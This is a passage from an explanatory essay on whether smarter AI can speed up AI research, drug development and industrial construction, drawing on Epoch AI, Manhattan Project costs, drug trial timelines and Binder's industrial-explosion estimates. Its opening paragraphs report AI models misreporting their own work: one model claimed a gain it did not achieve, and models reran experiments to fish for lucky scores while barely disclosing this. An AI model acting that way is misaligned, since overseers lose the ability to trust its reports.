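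AI does much worse when it has to do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

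Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. This is a serious problem for self-improvement by thought, because a system that misleads itself or its successors about what works will build on mistakes. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better, but knowing the method was not enough to match its results.

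The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. The comparison also covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most earlier tests covered only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

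These failures are compatible with the doubled pace at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

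As long as people do some of the work, they limit the speed of the whole loop. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. A more intelligent AI could speed it up further only by taking over part of the last tenth.

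## How far more thinking can shorten experiments and construction

The same arithmetic applies to any project that needs physical work. The effect of a much better thinker depends on how much of the project is thinking, and on whether better ideas can also reduce the physical work.

### The factories behind the atomic bomb

People often remember the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as the work of brilliant physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows where the money went up to the end of 1945:

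| Part of the project | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |

About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. Wellerstein thinks Germany failed to build one because it never got close to industrial production, although its scientists were not far behind in their understanding.

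Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites these figures in his Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* to argue that bottlenecks will limit what AI can do. The project would have been only about 8 percent cheaper if Los Alamos and the other research had cost nothing.

But thinking's share of the cost is a poor measure of how much it mattered. Without the physics, nobody would have known what to build at Oak Ridge or Hanford. Engineers also had to design the plants, and that thinking is included in the 80 percent. The physicists were cheap compared with the factories, but that doesn't mean better physicists would have made little difference.

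Better ideas could have reduced construction. The project spent about a billion dollars on three uranium plants, each using a different method, and built the heavy-water plants as a backup that it hardly used. Someone who had known from the start which methods would work best might have saved part of that money.

The design of the bomb mattered as well. After the first test, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for one bomb to make several bombs of a more efficient design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would have taken time. One of Wellerstein's readers guesses that there was enough for three or more. If so, a better design would have produced as many bombs as tripling the output of the uranium plants.

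Mukunda's own example from aviation supports this point. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights realised that a pilot could keep an unstable aircraft in the air by constantly correcting it. They still needed experiments, but theirs were cheap and quick, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

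### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people follow, in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III checks this in many more patients.

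Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, review many estimates of how long this takes. The most complete breakdown comes from a 2010 model based on data from 13 large companies. The third column here is a rough classification and not part of the model:

| Stage | Months | What takes the time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 12 | Thinking and laboratory work | 80% |
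| Turning it into a promising candidate | 18 | Thinking and laboratory work | 75% |
| Improving the candidate | 24 | Thinking and laboratory work | 85% |
| Tests in cells and animals | 12 | Laboratory work | 69% |
| Phase I | 18 | Waiting on volunteers | 54% |
| Phase II | 30 | Waiting on patients | 34% |
| Phase III | 30 | Waiting on patients | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 18 | Thinking and administration | 91% |

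The total is 162 months, or 13.5 years. Suppose, very generously, that the first three stages and the last are nothing but thinking. If thinking took no time, the total would fall by 72 months to 90, or 7.5 years, making the process less than twice as fast. If instead half of the work in the first three stages is laboratory work, the total would be almost ten years.

Trials have become longer since then. The time from the start of Phase I to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Part of this time is due to poor organisation. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that gaps between trials add about 17 months to a typical programme, and that enrolling patients for a trial takes about 16 months. A company could remove most of the gaps by planning each trial before the previous one ends. Enrolment is harder to shorten because it depends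 on finding people who have the disease and are willing to take part.

Better thinking could also help people find targets sooner and avoid failures, two important benefits that this calculation leaves out. It starts only once someone has chosen a target, and it ignores projects that fail. Multiplying the chances in the table gives a project about a 4 percent chance of getting from target to launch, and a drug that enters Phase I about a 12 percent chance. If a company could tell in advance which drugs would fail, it could get eight or nine times as many approved drugs from the same number of Phase I trials, though each drug would take just as long and many more would need expensive Phase III trials.

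Nobody knows how much of this gain is possible. In one analysis that Kimmitt and Vieira cite, 52 percent of failures in Phase II and III trials happened because the drug didn't work well enough, and 24 percent because of safety problems. A better thinker might have predicted some of these failures from published research. In other cases, nobody had yet observed the relevant biology, and reasoning alone could not have revealed it.

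### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to full approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its developer, Takeda, reports that about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on a placebo, according to the tracker. The FDA should decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research doesn't think "first AI-approved drug" is the right term for a compound identified in 2020.

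Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a progressive scarring of the lungs), is a clearer example. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug reached Phase I about 30 months after the AI identified the target, according to the review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. The same work takes 66 months in the 2010 model, so AI may have saved about three years.

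In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in Phase III had received the drug. Each patient will take it or a placebo for a year, but the main results are not due until October 2029, according to the tracker. Enrolling about 320 patients at 47 centres probably accounts for much of the extra time. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well.

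Across all such drugs, AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of roughly 60 molecules from AI-focused companies. Between 80 and 90 percent passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 percent passed Phase II, which is normal. The review's explanation is that Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves acceptably in the body, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients.

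A separate comparison of small companies found the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, substantially more than other programmes, but that they did no better in Phase II. Too few had reached the end of Phase III to compare. There have also been prominent failures, such as a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI and that got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

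These results are weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, because companies designed most of the drugs several years ago with much weaker systems. If today's AI designed a perfect candidate this month, the drug would finish Phase II around the end of 2031 and go on sale around the end of 2035 on the 2010 timetable.

### Machines that build more machines

Patients respond to drugs at their own pace, but construction can speed up if there are more builders. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how AI could produce more builders in three stages:

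1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI tells human workers what to do, perhaps through headsets or phones. Forethought guesses that better workers, better-run companies and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots make more robots, along with the factories and machines they need. The number of robots might at first double in about a year.
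3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things from tiny parts. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought thinks that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

The third stage is much more speculative than the other two, because although fruit flies can double their numbers in days, they can't build computer chips.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do, that robots and chips replace the workers, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Using John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest growth such an economy could achieve, Binder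 estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays, even if nobody invented anything new.

He reasons that the supply of workers now limits growth. A new factory is useless without people to run it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

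Growth would start slowly because there are few robots today. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He adds that if robots could do only 19 tasks out of 20, people could move into the remaining jobs, and output could grow about twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That assumes people can retrain for those jobs and live where the work is.

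### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder then asked how much faster growth could be with better technology. Every machine takes energy to build, so a growing economy has to produce that energy first. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If the payback time is T, and all the energy goes into building more of the system, the shortest possible doubling time is

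T × ln 2, or about 0.69 × T.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a design that would take only 10.4 days, even counting the energy used to make batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines. Most of the material in a normal panel is there to make it last for decades, but this panel only has to last a year, so it can be a thin plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground. At that rate, solar capacity could double in about seven days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and counting the time needed to build them raises it to 16. Across all four of the paper's designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

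The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Robots can do all the work, and there are plenty of them.
- Manufacturers can mass-produce perovskite tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing layers and are not yet in use at scale.
- A battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours can last a year. The most direct way to prove this is to run it for a year.
- Nothing else holds up construction. Binder thinks that chips, robots and complex machinery might, because they have much longer supply chains.

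Growth this fast would soon reach physical limits. World power use is about 18 terawatts, and covering all land with panels would produce about 6,000, according to Binder's table. That is between eight and nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short much earlier, at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

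Binder calculated a maximum speed rather than forecasting the actual one. A reader who reposted the podcast interview in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, seems right that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. Still, the calculation seriously undermines the assumption that today's pace of construction is a fixed limit. Most of the gain comes from a change in design, which is the kind of improvement that better thinking can provide.

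### How hard particular technologies would be

Hardly anyone has made a similar estimate for other technologies, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published in July. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Researchers have studied how capable such systems might become, but rarely how much work a spacecraft like that would take. Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

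1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers can then vary the assumptions in the second step and see how much the answer changes. Binder's work on solar power is the only public example Epoch AI could think of.

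Epoch AI suggests that researchers start by asking what a billion AI systems that merely match top human experts could build, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If those systems could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, researchers would at least learn which further abilities matter.

Another objection is that engineering on paper rarely works. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could get one there and gunpowder couldn't. His equation is

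change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Engineers can rule out some rocket designs by calculation, without building them. Ignoring gravity and air, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second must weigh 7.4 times as much at launch as at the end of its burn to reach the roughly 8 kilometres a second needed for orbit. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second, closer to that of gunpowder, the ratio is almost 3,000, which makes the design hopeless.

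The other success is the writer Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator and relay signals around most of the world. The technology to do this arrived about 19 years later.

Both men reached their conclusions by reasoning from known physics, so they are good examples of what thought can do without new experiments. But Epoch AI chose them because they succeeded, and acknowledges that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. They are also better evidence that reasoning can establish whether something is possible than that it can do the third step, estimating how long it would take. Tsiolkovsky's equation, for example, can't predict how many engines would fail before one worked. Time estimates will probably be most reliable where most of the work is repetitive building, as with solar panels, and least reliable where engineers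 have to discover by trial why something fails.

### Why so little had changed by mid-2026

In July 2026 Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that superhuman AI was "certainly here" but the world was much the same. People still commuted and sat in front of computers. AI had not significantly disrupted employment, and productivity growth was fairly strong but not amazing. There were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier, although many people had expected AI to replace them before it replaced mathematicians.

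The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other "frictions", including regulation and the time organisations take to change. Others, such as Chollet and Sosin, argue in different ways that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains.

The success in mathematics is weak evidence for diminishing returns, because great theorems rarely affect the economy quickly, whoever proves them. Productivity probably wouldn't have jumped in 2026 if a person had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Smith was also writing very soon after the breakthroughs. Drugs take a decade to test, and even in Binder's fast scenario electricity generation takes four years to double. An economy on the way to an industrial explosion could look much like the one Smith described.

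Another possible reason for AI's small economic effect in 2026 is that it is not yet capable enough. Binder thinks current systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work, and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed. If he is right, the small effect tells us little about how much a more capable AI could do.

Regulation explains only some of the delay. The regulator's review and the launch take 18 of the 162 months in the drug timetable. The law also requires the earlier trials, but even without that law, doctors would need trials to find out whether most drugs work. Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but probably not stop it, because some country would want the profits. That argument works better for robot factories than for medicines, because moving a trial abroad doesn't make patients respond sooner.

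Slow adoption has better support. The companies that build AI also use it most, and METR's evidence suggests that one of them has roughly doubled its pace of progress. But those companies mostly write software, which they can test in minutes, so a drug company that adopts AI just as fully may not see the same gain.

Drug trials could eventually help distinguish between these explanations. If frictions are the main problem, companies that reorganise around AI should shorten the gaps between trials and enrol patients faster, even if their drugs fail as often as before. If today's AI also understands disease much better than earlier systems did, the Phase II success rate should rise well above 40 percent for drugs whose targets it chose. If that rate has not risen by the early 2030s, the likelier explanation is that the data lacked the necessary facts about biology, which researchers still have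 to discover in a laboratory or clinic.
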